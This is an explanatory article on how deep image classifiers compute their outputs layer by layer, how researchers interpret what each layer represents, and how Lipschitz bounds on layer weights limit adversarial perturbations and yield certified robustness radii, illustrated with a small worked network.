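# How deep networks classify layer by layer, and how crafted inputs exploit each layer's representation

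## How a deep network classifies an input layer by layer

A deep neural network is a long chain of simple mathematical functions, called layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. An image classifier starts from pixel values and ends with one score for each class, such as "cat" or "lorry". The class with the highest score is the network's answer. Modern classifiers are accurate on ordinary images, but, as Szegedy and colleagues first reported, changes to the pixels that are too small for a person to notice can change the answer. Finding where this fault arises between the pixels and the scores takes some knowledge of what each layer calculates.

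Much of the evidence comes from four datasets of labelled images. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, all greyscale and 28×28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, with 10,000 used for testing (*ResNet*, 2025). CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes. ImageNet is far larger. Its 2012 version has 1,000 classes, 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images, and He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) used it to test the networks in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*.

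### From pixels to scores

In symbols, a network with n layers calculates

f(x) = fₙ(fₙ₋₁(… f₂(f₁(x)) …)),

where x is the input written as a list of numbers, or vector. The last function is the output layer and the others are hidden layers. The vector that a layer produces for an input is that layer's representation of the input, and the individual numbers in it are activations.

The simplest kind of layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases, so each outgoing number is a weighted sum of the incoming ones plus a constant. It then applies a nonlinear activation function to each of these sums separately. The usual choice for hidden layers is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinearity, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer, because a linear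 function of a linear function is also linear. As the textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* points out, a network whose hidden layers all use ReLU is piecewise linear, meaning that the space of inputs divides into regions, and inside each region the scores are a linear function of the input plus a constant.

The chapter's example network for MNIST has 784 inputs (one per pixel), a hidden layer of 512 ReLU units and ten outputs, for a total of about 407,000 weights and biases. After five passes through the training images, it classified 97.0% of the test images correctly.

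The numbers that leave the last layer are logits, one score per class. A function named softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Each probability lies between 0 and 1, and together they sum to 1. Softmax never alters the ranking of the classes, so one can read the decision directly from the logits. Adding the same constant to every logit changes nothing, which means that only the differences between them count. The difference that matters most for robustness is the margin, the logit of the correct class y minus the highest of the other logits:

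margin = z_y − max z_j, taken over all classes j other than y.

The decision is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. The size of the margin is how far the two leading scores must move relative to each other before the decision changes.

Leaving biases aside, the last layer computes the logit of class c as the dot product of that class's row of weights, w_c, with the last hidden representation, h. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) treats each row as a direction that measures evidence for its class. The gap between the logits of classes y and j is (w_y − w_j)·h, so a change in h affects the gap only through its component along w_y − w_j. In ResNet-18, a common ImageNet classifier, the 1,000 class directions lie in a 512-dimensional space, so they cannot all be at right angles to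 one another, which is an instance of superposition.

### A forward pass by hand

A network with two inputs, two hidden units and two classes is small enough to calculate on paper. Let both weight matrices be [[2, −1], [−1, 2]], with ReLU after the first, no biases, and the input (1.0, 0.9). The hidden layer gives

- 2 × 1.0 − 1 × 0.9 = 1.1
- −1 × 1.0 + 2 × 0.9 = 0.8

Both values are positive and ReLU leaves them as they are. (For the input (0.4, 0.9) the first sum would be −0.1, and ReLU would replace it with zero.) The output layer repeats the operation on the hidden values:

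- 2 × 1.1 − 1 × 0.8 = 1.4
- −1 × 1.1 + 2 × 0.8 = 0.5

The logits are therefore (1.4, 0.5), which softmax converts to probabilities of about 0.711 and 0.289. The network picks class 1, and if that is the correct label, the margin is 0.9. The decision depends on a small difference between the two inputs, which each layer tripled, from 0.1 to 0.3 in the hidden values and then to 0.9 in the logits.

### Convolutions, shortcuts and transformers

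Real image classifiers rarely connect every pixel to every unit, because a 224×224 colour image contains 150,528 numbers and a single fully connected unit would need a weight for each. A convolutional layer instead slides a small filter, typically 3×3 pixels, across the image and computes a weighted sum with the same weights at every position. Each output depends only on a small neighbourhood, and a pattern that moves across the image produces the same response at its new position. A convolution is still linear and can be written as a weight matrix in which most entries are zero and the rest repeat, so the formulas above still hold.

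As an input passes through the 34-layer network of He and colleagues, its representation loses fine detail about position but covers more patterns. The first layer applies 64 filters and produces 64 grids of 112×112 numbers, called feature maps. Later layers shrink the maps from 56×56 to 28×28, 14×14 and finally 7×7, and the number of filters doubles at each of these steps, up to 512. The network then averages each of the 512 final maps into a single number, and an output layer calculates 1,000 logits from the resulting vector.

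The same network has residual connections, also called shortcuts or skip connections. A block of layers with input x calculates a correction F(x), and the block's output is F(x) + x. Kaiming He and colleagues introduced this design because plain networks became harder to train as they grew deeper. On ImageNet, a plain 34-layer network had a validation error of 28.54%, against 27.94% for an 18-layer one, although the deeper network could in principle have copied the shallower one and used the additional layers to pass its output on unchanged. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network had the lower error, 25.03% against 27.88%. A disturbance in x reaches the addition directly through the shortcut as well as through F.

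A vision transformer uses no sliding filters after its first step. The design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts the image into square patches (196 for a 224×224 image and 16×16 patches), maps each patch to a vector, and adds a learned code for its position. One additional vector, the class token, joins the sequence. Each block then performs self-attention, in which every vector receives a weighted mixture of information from all the others, and passes each vector separately through a small two-layer network. Both steps have residual connections. After the last block, the classification layer reads only the class token. Self-attention lets any patch affect any other from the first block onwards, whereas in a convolutional network influence spreads gradually from neighbour to neighbour. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural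 Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) measured how far apart the interacting patches are and found a mixture of short and long distances in the lowest layers and only long ones in the highest. They also found that a transformer's lower and higher layers resemble each other much more than those of a residual convolutional network do. The short distances depended on the amount of training data. Large transformers trained only on ImageNet did not learn to work locally in their early layers, and they classified less well. Logits, softmax and margin mean the same in both designs, but a transformer is not piecewise linear, because the mixing weights in self-attention depend on the input.

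### What the labels train directly

Training sets the weights of these networks, starting from random values. For each training image, it computes a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Backpropagation then applies the chain rule from the last layer back to the first to find how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and gradient descent moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

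The label enters this calculation only at the output. In the worked example, with class 1 as the correct label, the loss is −ln 0.711, or about 0.34. Its derivatives with respect to the logits are the predicted probabilities minus the desired ones, (0.711 − 1, 0.289 − 0) = (−0.289, 0.289). Backpropagation through the second weight matrix gives derivatives of (−0.867, 0.867) with respect to the hidden values. The loss would fall if the first hidden value rose and the second fell, so training adjusts the first layer's weights to produce those changes. The direction of each change depends on the second layer's weights, and nothing in the calculation specifies what a hidden value should represent. If the two columns of the second matrix were swapped, training on the same label would lower the first hidden value and raise the second.

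Training data give the desired output for only the last layer, which is why the layers before it are called "hidden layers", according to the chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* in the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville. The early layers are free to encode any property of the image that helps the later ones lower the loss, even one that a person wouldn't use or couldn't see.

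A small example in *Feedforward Neural Networks* shows that a trained network can solve a task differently from how a person would. Given three true-or-false inputs, x, y and z, the network must output y when x is true and z when x is false. A person can solve this with two hidden units, one active when x and y are both true, the other when x is false and z is true. A network of the same shape, trained for 10,000 passes through the data, also solved it, with an error of at most 1%. One of its units roughly matched the design for "x and y". The other was active except when x is false and z is true, and it lowered the output when active. Other training runs can end with quite different weights. The chapter concludes that it is hard to explain why even this small network works, and that realistic networks have too many parameters for anyone to try.

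Training neither requires nor prevents features that people would recognise, so only measurement can show which features a given layer has. He and colleagues mention earlier networks that attach auxiliary classifiers to a few intermediate layers, which brings the label closer to the middle of the network.

### Measuring a change to the input

To call a change small, one needs a way to measure it. Let δ = x′ − x be the difference between an altered input x′ and the original x, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. Two measures, or norms, dominate the literature:

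- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²). It can stay small when many pixels change a little.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|. It places no limit on how many values change.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm that an attack's perturbation may have. For example, an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows each colour value of an 8-bit image to move by up to eight of its 255 steps, or about 3%. A budget means little unless its norm is stated. If every value moves by exactly 8/255, the L-infinity norm is 0.031 for any image, but the L2 norm is 0.88 for an MNIST digit, 1.74 for a CIFAR image and 12.2 for a 224×224 ImageNet image, because larger images have more values to move.

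An adversarial example is an input x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε that the network misclassifies although its true class is still that of x. The change has pushed the logit margin below zero. No formula can check what an image shows, so researchers choose a budget ε small enough that a person would still give the original label, and use the norm in place of human judgement. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, concede that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly. For instance, moving a finely textured image sideways by one pixel can produce a large norm but hardly any visible difference. A network that resists every change within the budget may therefore still misclassify an image after a larger change that people would overlook.

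Attacks also differ in the error they aim to cause. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, so it only has to raise some other logit above the correct class's. A targeted attack must make the logit of a class chosen in advance exceed all the others. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, note that untargeted success can be rather trivial on ImageNet, which has separate classes for Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes. Getting a dog classified as an aeroplane is a stronger result. The choice of target affects the reported difficulty, so Carlini and Wagner give results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest.

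### What the attacker knows

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Knowledge makes the greatest practical difference for attacks that alter inputs to a trained network. A white-box attacker knows the architecture and all the weights, and so can run the network privately, read the representation at every layer, and use backpropagation to calculate how each pixel affects any logit or hidden activation.

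A black-box attacker can submit inputs and observe outputs but cannot see the layers in between. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists several degrees of this access: the number of queries may be limited, the system may return full probabilities or only the winning class, and the attacker may or may not have the training data. Without the weights, the attacker cannot directly calculate a gradient or target a chosen hidden layer. Still, keeping the weights secret protects a network less than it seems to. Carlini and Wagner point to earlier work in which attackers used a network's answers to train a substitute, attacked the substitute with full access, and then used the altered images against the original.

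For this reason, researchers who test a defence normally assume the attacker has complete knowledge of it, even if a real attacker would know less. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* adds that robustness against white-box attackers implies robustness against black-box ones, but the reverse does not follow, because a defence that works only while its weights stay secret may not be robust once they are known.

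## Finding out what a layer represents

Anyone with white-box access to a network can print the activations of any layer, but the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent. To find out which properties of an image they encode, researchers usually start with a single unit. In a convolutional layer, a unit normally means one filter and its feature map, so it has an activation at every position in the image.

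### The images that most excite a unit

The simplest method is to run a large collection of images through the network and look at the ones that activate a unit most strongly. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, did this with an eight-layer ImageNet classifier modelled on AlexNet, a convolutional network that had set a record on ImageNet the year before. They took the nine strongest activations of each unit and used a "deconvnet" to find which part of each image was responsible. A deconvnet runs the network's operations in reverse. It keeps one activation, sets the rest of the layer to zero, and carries that activation back to the pixels through flipped copies of the same filters. AlexNet uses max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region of a feature map, and the deconvnet returns each such value to the position it came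 from.

Units in the second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Third-layer units responded to textures, such as mesh, and to printed text. Fourth-layer units responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and fifth-layer units to whole objects, including keyboards and dogs in many poses.

Such pictures are easy to misread. The strongest images for one fifth-layer unit seemed to have little in common until the deconvnet showed the unit responding to the grass in the background. More generally, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) explain in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* that if a photograph of a bird on a branch excites a unit, the cause could be the bird or the branch. They add that the top nine images may show only one of several kinds of input that excite the unit, and that the collection may not contain the most informative images.

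The deconvnet settles some of these cases, but its pictures are sharp partly because it uses the recorded positions of the maxima, which come from the original image. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reports that on a network without max-pooling, which has no such positions to record, the method produced no sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers.

### Images optimised to excite a unit

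A second method creates the image instead of searching for one. It starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the unit's activation a(x), while the weights stay fixed:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ,

where η is the step size. This is activation maximisation, also called feature visualisation. Its advantage over photographs is that whatever appears in the final image is there because it raised the activation, so a branch that merely tends to accompany birds should drop out.

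Without further constraints, the method mostly produces noise. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that a network classifies as a bell pepper but in which a person sees only fine-grained patterns. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes these patterns as closely related to adversarial examples, and the methods for producing both follow a gradient with respect to the pixels. To get a recognisable image, researchers subtract a penalty R(x) from the activation, such as one for abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. They may also shift and rotate the image slightly between steps, or search only among images that can be generated by a second network trained to produce realistic pictures.

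Stronger constraints make the result look more natural, but they also make it harder to tell what came from the unit and what came from the constraint. For example, if an image generator serves as the constraint and the result is a realistic image of a dog, the realism could come entirely from the generator.

Optimisation also tends to find one extreme example. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit whose optimised image suggested the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. When the optimisation had to produce several different images, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the unit was better described as responding to fur texture. The photographs that activated it included one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. Units that respond to several unrelated things are called "polysemantic", and no single picture or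 label describes them properly.

### Edges, textures, parts and objects

The usual account is that a convolutional classifier detects simple patterns in its early layers and objects in its later ones. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a post announcing the article of the same name, lists edges, textures, patterns, parts and objects as the sequence for the network GoogLeNet.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made a more rigorous case for some of these features in the same network, also known as InceptionV1. They claimed that certain units in an early layer detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and gave seven kinds of evidence. Optimised images contained curves, and so did the photographs with the highest activations. Artificial curves excited the units strongly near the expected orientation, but straight lines and sharp corners did not. As an image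 rotated, one unit gradually stopped activating and the unit for the next orientation took over. The other three kinds of evidence concern the weights. Those leading into the units resemble a procedure for detecting curves, later units for circles and spirals use the curve units' output as expected, and weights set by hand to detect curves largely reproduced the units' behaviour. Olah and colleagues concede that something else might, in rare cases, also activate the units. Their evidence is still much stronger than a row of similar photographs, and few claims about individual units are as well supported.

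Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced inspection by eye with a score. They assembled a dataset called Broden, in which people had labelled scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared these regions with the labelled regions for each of 1,197 concepts. The score is intersection over union:

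IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in either region), totalled over the dataset.

A unit counted as a detector if its best-matching concept scored above 0.04. In AlexNet, colours and textures dominated the first two convolutional layers, and more object and part detectors emerged in the fifth. The threshold is low, so a detector may match its concept only loosely, but the ranking of the networks stayed the same when Bau and colleagues changed it. The method also cannot name a concept that is missing from Broden. Human raters accepted 71% of its labels for interpretable units in the fifth layer and 37% in the first. For labels written by people, they accepted 91% and 82% respectively.

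Even if a network's late layers contain units for objects, its final decision may depend on texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and Michaelis, 2018) used images whose shape and texture matched different classes. When shown a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, a standard ResNet-50 (a 50-layer residual network) assigned 63.9% probability to "Indian elephant". People mostly classify such images by shape.

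This preference depends heavily on the training images. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) measured how often a network chose the shape's class, counting only cases where it chose either the shape's or the texture's. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training chose the shape's class in 19.5% of these cases. Colour distortion, blur, noise, milder cropping and longer training together raised this to 62.2%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. The progression from edges to objects therefore describes fairly well what activates many units in convolutional networks, but it is a poor guide to which of those properties decide the class.

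The labels come from ordinary photographs and can fail on other inputs. Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, made 500,000 adversarial images and compared those that activated each unit most strongly with the real photographs that did the same. In VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, one late unit responded to birds' heads in real photographs. Among the adversarial images, it responded to assorted objects that the network misclassified as birds, but not to actual birds altered so that the network classified them as something else. Dong and colleagues conclude that such units never detected birds' heads. A more cautious reading is that the unit's activation serves as evidence for the bird classes, usually because a bird's head is present, and that an attack aimed at those classes has to activate the unit in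 some other way.

### Reconstructing an image from a layer

Labels for single units leave open how much of the image the whole layer preserves. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, tested this by trying to recover an image x₀ from its representation Φ(x₀) alone. Starting from noise, they adjusted an image x to minimise

R(x) + C ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² / ‖Φ(x₀)‖²,

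where R penalises unnatural images and C sets the weight given to matching the representation.

The reconstructions from the first few layers of AlexNet and two later networks were almost exact. Those from the remaining convolutional layers still showed details of the particular image, but became blurrier with depth. The fully connected layers produced arrangements of similar parts, sometimes with several copies of the animal at different positions and sizes. Even AlexNet's 1,000 logits retained some details of the individual photograph. So a classifier keeps much more information about an image than it needs to classify it.

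A reconstruction is only one of many images that share nearly the same representation, which an attacker can exploit. Starting from different noise gave different reconstructions. For an abstract painting, the general texture survived from run to run, but the edges and coloured patches moved. Features that stay constant across reconstructions are better evidence of what the layer encodes than any single picture, although even these can come from R. Blur may mean that the layer lost the detail or that the optimisation failed to recover it. Mahendran and Vedaldi checked for failure by passing the reconstructions back through the network. With a suitable C for each layer, more than 80% usually received the same class as the original.

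### What a linear probe can read

A probe tests for a property chosen in advance. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, freeze a trained network, take the representation hₖ at layer k, and train only the matrix W and the vector b in

p = softmax(W hₖ + b)

to predict the label. The probe is the same kind of classifier as a network's own output layer, moved to an earlier position, and training it leaves the network unchanged. Its error shows how well flat boundaries in the layer's activation space can separate the classes.

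For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the error on validation images fell with depth:

| Position in the network | Channels | Probe error |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 99% |
| Blocks 1–3 | 256 | 94% to 88% |
| Blocks 4–7 | 512 | 87% to 76% |
| Blocks 8–13 | 1,024 | 77% to 51% |
| Blocks 14–16 | 2,048 | 41% to 31% |

The error rose only once from one block to the next, by one percentage point at the eighth block. The exact values for early layers need careful interpretation because Alain and Bengio kept the probes small by pooling each feature map to a single number. For the input, this leaves three numbers per photograph. Later probes also had more channels. But the error fell from 77% to 51% across six blocks that all have 1,024 channels, so probe size can't account for the whole trend.

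Linear probes become more accurate with depth even though later layers cannot contain more information about the image than earlier ones. If a later layer Z depends on the image X only through an earlier layer Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Accuracy rises because the information becomes easier for a linear classifier to use. Suppose the class depends on whether a number x is far from zero in either direction. No single threshold on x separates the two classes, but two hidden units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), add up to |x|, and one threshold on that sum does. A linear probe therefore succeeds on the hidden units after failing on x, although the layer has added no information.

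A probe can have low error even on a layer that was never trained. In a small MNIST network with random, untrained weights, the probe error fell from 8% at the input to 2% in the best later layers. Showing that training improved a layer therefore requires comparing its probe error with that of an untrained network.

### Readable information that the network does not use

A successful probe shows that a layer contains the information in a form that a linear classifier can read, but the network's later layers may not use it. For example, if a ten-class network's last hidden representation h has 512 dimensions, the output layer's ten rows of weights span at most ten of them. This leaves at least 502 independent directions along which h can change without altering any logit. If the background colour were encoded only in those directions, a probe could read it with perfect accuracy even though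 it had no effect on the network's decision.

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* used images with conflicting shape and texture to train linear probes on ImageNet networks that classify mostly by texture. Chance accuracy was 6.25%. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the probes identified shape with 77.9% accuracy and texture with 65.6%. Near the end of ResNet-50, they reached 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Shape accuracy then declined towards the output in both networks, so their final stages appear to remove some of the shape information that the convolutions had extracted.

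Such information also varies in location and detail. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) located most of the overall shape information in the last few layers in *Shape or Texture*. They add that a layer can encode an object's shape without encoding each pixel's class.

To find out whether the network uses a property, one has to change that property and watch the output. Zeiler and Fergus did this crudely by sliding a grey square over the image. On a photograph of a car, the strongest fifth-layer unit responded to the lettering on the bodywork, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to a wheel, so someone who looked only at that unit would have explained the decision wrongly. A more precise test removes one direction from the representation h itself and recalculates the margin.

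### Single units or directions

All the unit-based methods assume that single units are the right things to name. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues tested this assumption in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Let φ(x) be a layer's representation and eᵢ the vector with a one in position i and zeros elsewhere. The images that most activate unit i are those with the largest φ(x)·eᵢ. Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a random direction v, which mixes all the units, and collected the images with the largest φ(x)·v.

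On MNIST, single units and random directions both gave rows of digits that shared a stroke or loop. With AlexNet and ImageNet photographs, the rows for random directions again looked as meaningful as the rows for single units. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" concluded that meaning in the higher layers belongs to the space of activations as a whole, and that individual units have no special status.

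The evidence was rows of example images judged by eye. In a late layer, where images of the same class lie close together, the most extreme images along almost any direction may come from one or two classes and so resemble each other. Some MNIST rows for random directions consist almost entirely of twos or fives.

Network Dissection measured how rotating a layer's representation changes the number of concepts that individual units detect. Bau and colleagues took the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, and multiplied the representation by a random rotation Q, so that each new coordinate was a mixture of the old units. The rotated representation holds the same information, and a network that first applies Qᵀ to undo the rotation would classify every image as before. Yet the number of different concepts with a matching detector fell by 80%. Partial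 rotations produced smaller losses, which grew with the angle.

The results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. The first compared how coherent the top images looked, while the second counted distinct concepts that matched labelled regions, which is a stricter test. *Feature Visualization* reports from experience that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than single units do, which is consistent with both results. Units probably have this advantage because ReLU acts on each one separately, so the network treats these axes differently from other directions. Units are a reasonable place to start when tracing an attack, but the polysemantic ones show that looking at single units is not enough.

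### More features than dimensions

If a feature need not coincide with a unit, the natural generalisation is that it corresponds to a direction. The linear representation hypothesis states this as a formula. For a layer with d dimensions and M features, the representation of an input x is approximately

h(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ(x) vⱼ, with j running from 1 to M,

where vⱼ is the direction of feature j and aⱼ(x) is the strength of that feature in the input. If two inputs differ mainly in feature j, by an amount k, their representations should differ by about k vⱼ. The evidence that Stevinson and colleagues cite in favour includes experiments in which changing h along such a direction changed the output, so the network was using the feature. Their examples are the language of a text, the state of a board game and geographic locations, and none comes from an image classifier.

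When M is no larger than d, the directions can all be at right angles. Superposition is the case in which M exceeds d, some directions overlap, and a decoder can still approximately recover the strengths aⱼ. With directions of length one, reading feature j by projecting h onto its direction gives

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all i other than j.

The second term is interference. Suppose five features share two dimensions, with directions spaced 72° apart around a circle. Neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31, and all other pairs have −0.81. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the readings for features 1 to 5 are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. ReLU with a small negative bias removes all the false readings. If features 2 and 5 are present instead, each reads 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while feature 1, which is absent, reads 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. Superposition works well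 when few features are active together, but an input that activates the wrong combination can produce a false reading larger than the true ones. Stevinson and colleagues propose this interference as one cause of adversarial examples.

In ResNet-18's output layer, some of the 1,000 class directions must overlap, since at most 512 of them can be at right angles to one another. The minimum overlap can be calculated from the N × N matrix of dot products between N class directions of length one in d dimensions. Its diagonal sums to N and its rank is at most d, so the squares of its entries sum to at least N²/d. For N = 1,000 and d = 512 that is about 1,953, of which the diagonal contributes 1,000. The remaining 953, spread over the 999,000 off-diagonal entries, gives a root-mean-square dot product of at least 0.031, which corresponds to an angle of about 88°. The shortage of dimensions therefore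 requires only a slight departure from right angles. Larger overlaps have to come from what the network learned, for instance when similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, share part of their representation.

### Sparse autoencoders

For the output layer, one can read the class directions straight from the weights. Hidden layers come with no such list. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover one from the activations. It is a small network that takes a representation h from the frozen classifier and calculates

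a = ReLU(W h + b) and ĥ = Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ,

usually with many more entries in a than in h. Training adjusts W, b and the directions vⱼ to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ |aⱼ|.

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction of h, and the second keeps most of the strengths at zero. The directions vⱼ have a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths a and lengthening the vⱼ. The reconstruction has the form proposed by the linear representation hypothesis, and it provides a list of candidate features that nobody had to name beforehand. Researchers then interpret each feature with the methods used for units, starting with the images that activate it most strongly, and can misread it in the same ways.

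The features an autoencoder finds depend on the number of features and the value of λ, both chosen by the researcher. A different choice can merge two features or split one into several. The penalty can also merge features that occur together. If two perpendicular features always occur together with strength 1, listing them separately gives a penalty of 2λ, whereas one direction halfway between them, with strength √2, reconstructs h equally well with a penalty of only about 1.41λ. The autoencoder would then learn a single feature where the classifier may have two that later layers can use separately. Unlike fitting a linear probe, training an autoencoder is not a convex problem, so two runs can reach different local minima and produce different lists of features.

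The reconstruction error h − ĥ matters most when studying attacks. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs learns to reconstruct ordinary combinations of features. If an attack moves h in a direction missing from the autoencoder's list of features, the change goes into the reconstruction error, and the active features may look almost normal even though the classifier's margin has turned negative. Stevinson and colleagues worked with class directions in the output layer partly to avoid the approximation error that autoencoders and probes introduce.

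## Calculating how much each layer can enlarge a small change

An adversarial example succeeds only if a small change in the pixels changes the logits by enough to overcome the margin. Each layer's weights limit how much it can enlarge a change, and anyone who has the weights can calculate an upper bound without running an attack.

### The bound for one layer

Let g be a layer, and let x and x′ be two possible inputs to it. The Lipschitz constant of g is the smallest L for which

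‖g(x′) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ L ‖x′ − x‖₂

holds for every such pair. With a constant of 3, for example, the layer can at most triple the L2 distance between two inputs.

For a layer g(x) = ReLU(Wx + b), the inputs to ReLU at x and x′ differ by W(x′ − x), because the biases cancel. The factor by which W lengthens a vector depends on the vector's direction. The largest such factor is W's largest singular value, also called its operator norm and written ‖W‖. ReLU cannot lengthen the difference any further, because it keeps two positive numbers the same distance apart, maps two negative numbers to zero, and moves a positive and a negative number closer together. The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most ‖W‖.

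Szegedy and colleagues, who derived this bound in 2013, also treat max-pooling as never increasing distance. That is true when the pooled regions do not overlap, because a region's maximum cannot change by more than its most altered entry does. AlexNet's regions overlap, so one activation can be the maximum of up to four of them. When it is the maximum of all four, a change in it appears four times in the output, which doubles the change's L2 norm.

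Since the layers act in turn, their factors multiply:

L ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖Wₙ‖.

A residual block outputs F(x) + x, so if F has Lipschitz constant L_F, the block's constant is at most 1 + L_F. Stacking sixteen blocks with L_F = 1 gives a bound of 2¹⁶ = 65,536. Self-attention has no comparably simple bound, because its derivative can grow with the size of the input.

Calculating ‖W‖ is routine for a small matrix but harder for a convolution. Written out as a matrix, the first layer of the 34-layer residual network would have about 121 billion entries. Szegedy and colleagues used the Fourier transform, which splits an image into spatial frequencies. A convolution acts on the frequencies almost independently, so they could calculate the norm of a fairly small matrix at each frequency and take the largest norm. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) adapts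 the power method instead. The method starts with any vector v, replaces it with WᵀWv, rescales the result to length one and repeats, which turns v towards the direction that W stretches most. Backpropagation can calculate WᵀWv as the gradient of ½‖Wv‖² without writing out W. For the matrix [[2, −1], [−1, 2]] in the worked example, starting from (1, 0), the estimate of ‖W‖ is 2.98 after one repetition and 3.00 after two.

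### Two shifts of the same length

That matrix triples any vector along (1, −1) and leaves any vector along (1, 1) unchanged. Both layers of the worked example use it, so the product bound is 3 × 3 = 9. How much a change actually grows depends on its direction:

| | Original | Shift (−0.06, +0.06) | Shift (+0.06, +0.06) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (1.00, 0.90) | (0.94, 0.96) | (1.06, 0.96) |
| Hidden values | (1.10, 0.80) | (0.92, 0.98) | (1.16, 0.86) |
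| Logits | (1.40, 0.50) | (0.86, 1.04) | (1.46, 0.56) |
| Margin | 0.90 | −0.18 | 0.90 |
| Size of change at input | – | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Size of change in hidden values | – | 0.255 | 0.085 |
| Size of change in logits | – | 0.764 | 0.085 |

The shift (−0.06, +0.06) grows ninefold and changes the decision to class 2. The shift (+0.06, +0.06) has the same L2 and L-infinity norms, but it doesn't grow and leaves the margin unchanged. A perturbation budget limits only the length of a change, so the attacker can choose the direction.

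### The bounds for AlexNet

Szegedy and colleagues calculated the operator norm of every convolutional and fully connected layer in AlexNet. The running product is added here:

| Layer | Size | Upper bound | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 96 filters, 11×11 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Convolution 2 | 256 filters, 5×5 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Convolution 3 | 384 filters, 3×3 | 7 | 193 |
| Convolution 4 | 384 filters, 3×3 | 7.5 | 1,444 |
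| Convolution 5 | 256 filters, 3×3 | 11 | 15,881 |
| Fully connected 1 | 9,216 to 4,096 | 3.12 | 49,550 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4,096 to 4,096 | 4 | 198,198 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4,096 to 1,000 | 4 | 792,792 |

Together, the layers' bounds allow a change to grow by a factor of up to about 793,000, although no single bound is extreme. The first convolution can nearly triple a change, so instability can begin there. The table leaves out AlexNet's pooling and normalisation layers, which have their own factors.

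These are upper bounds, so a small bound rules out adversarial examples, but Szegedy and colleagues caution that a large one does not prove that such examples exist. They also suggested penalising the bounds during training, an idea that later work on robust training adopted.

### From a margin to a guarantee

How small the bound has to be depends on the margin. If a perturbation δ moves the logits by Δz, the gap between the logits of classes y and j changes by Δz_y − Δz_j, whose size is at most √2 ‖Δz‖₂ and therefore at most √2 L ‖δ‖₂. No perturbation can change a correct decision as long as

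‖δ‖₂ < margin / (√2 L).

The right-hand side is the certified radius, and no attack can change the network's decision with a shift smaller than this. In the worked example it is 0.9 / (√2 × 9) = 0.071. The decision changes along the line where the two inputs are equal, and the point (1.0, 0.9) lies exactly that far from the line, so the certified radius could not be any larger here. The successful shift had a norm of 0.085, which is only slightly larger than the radius.

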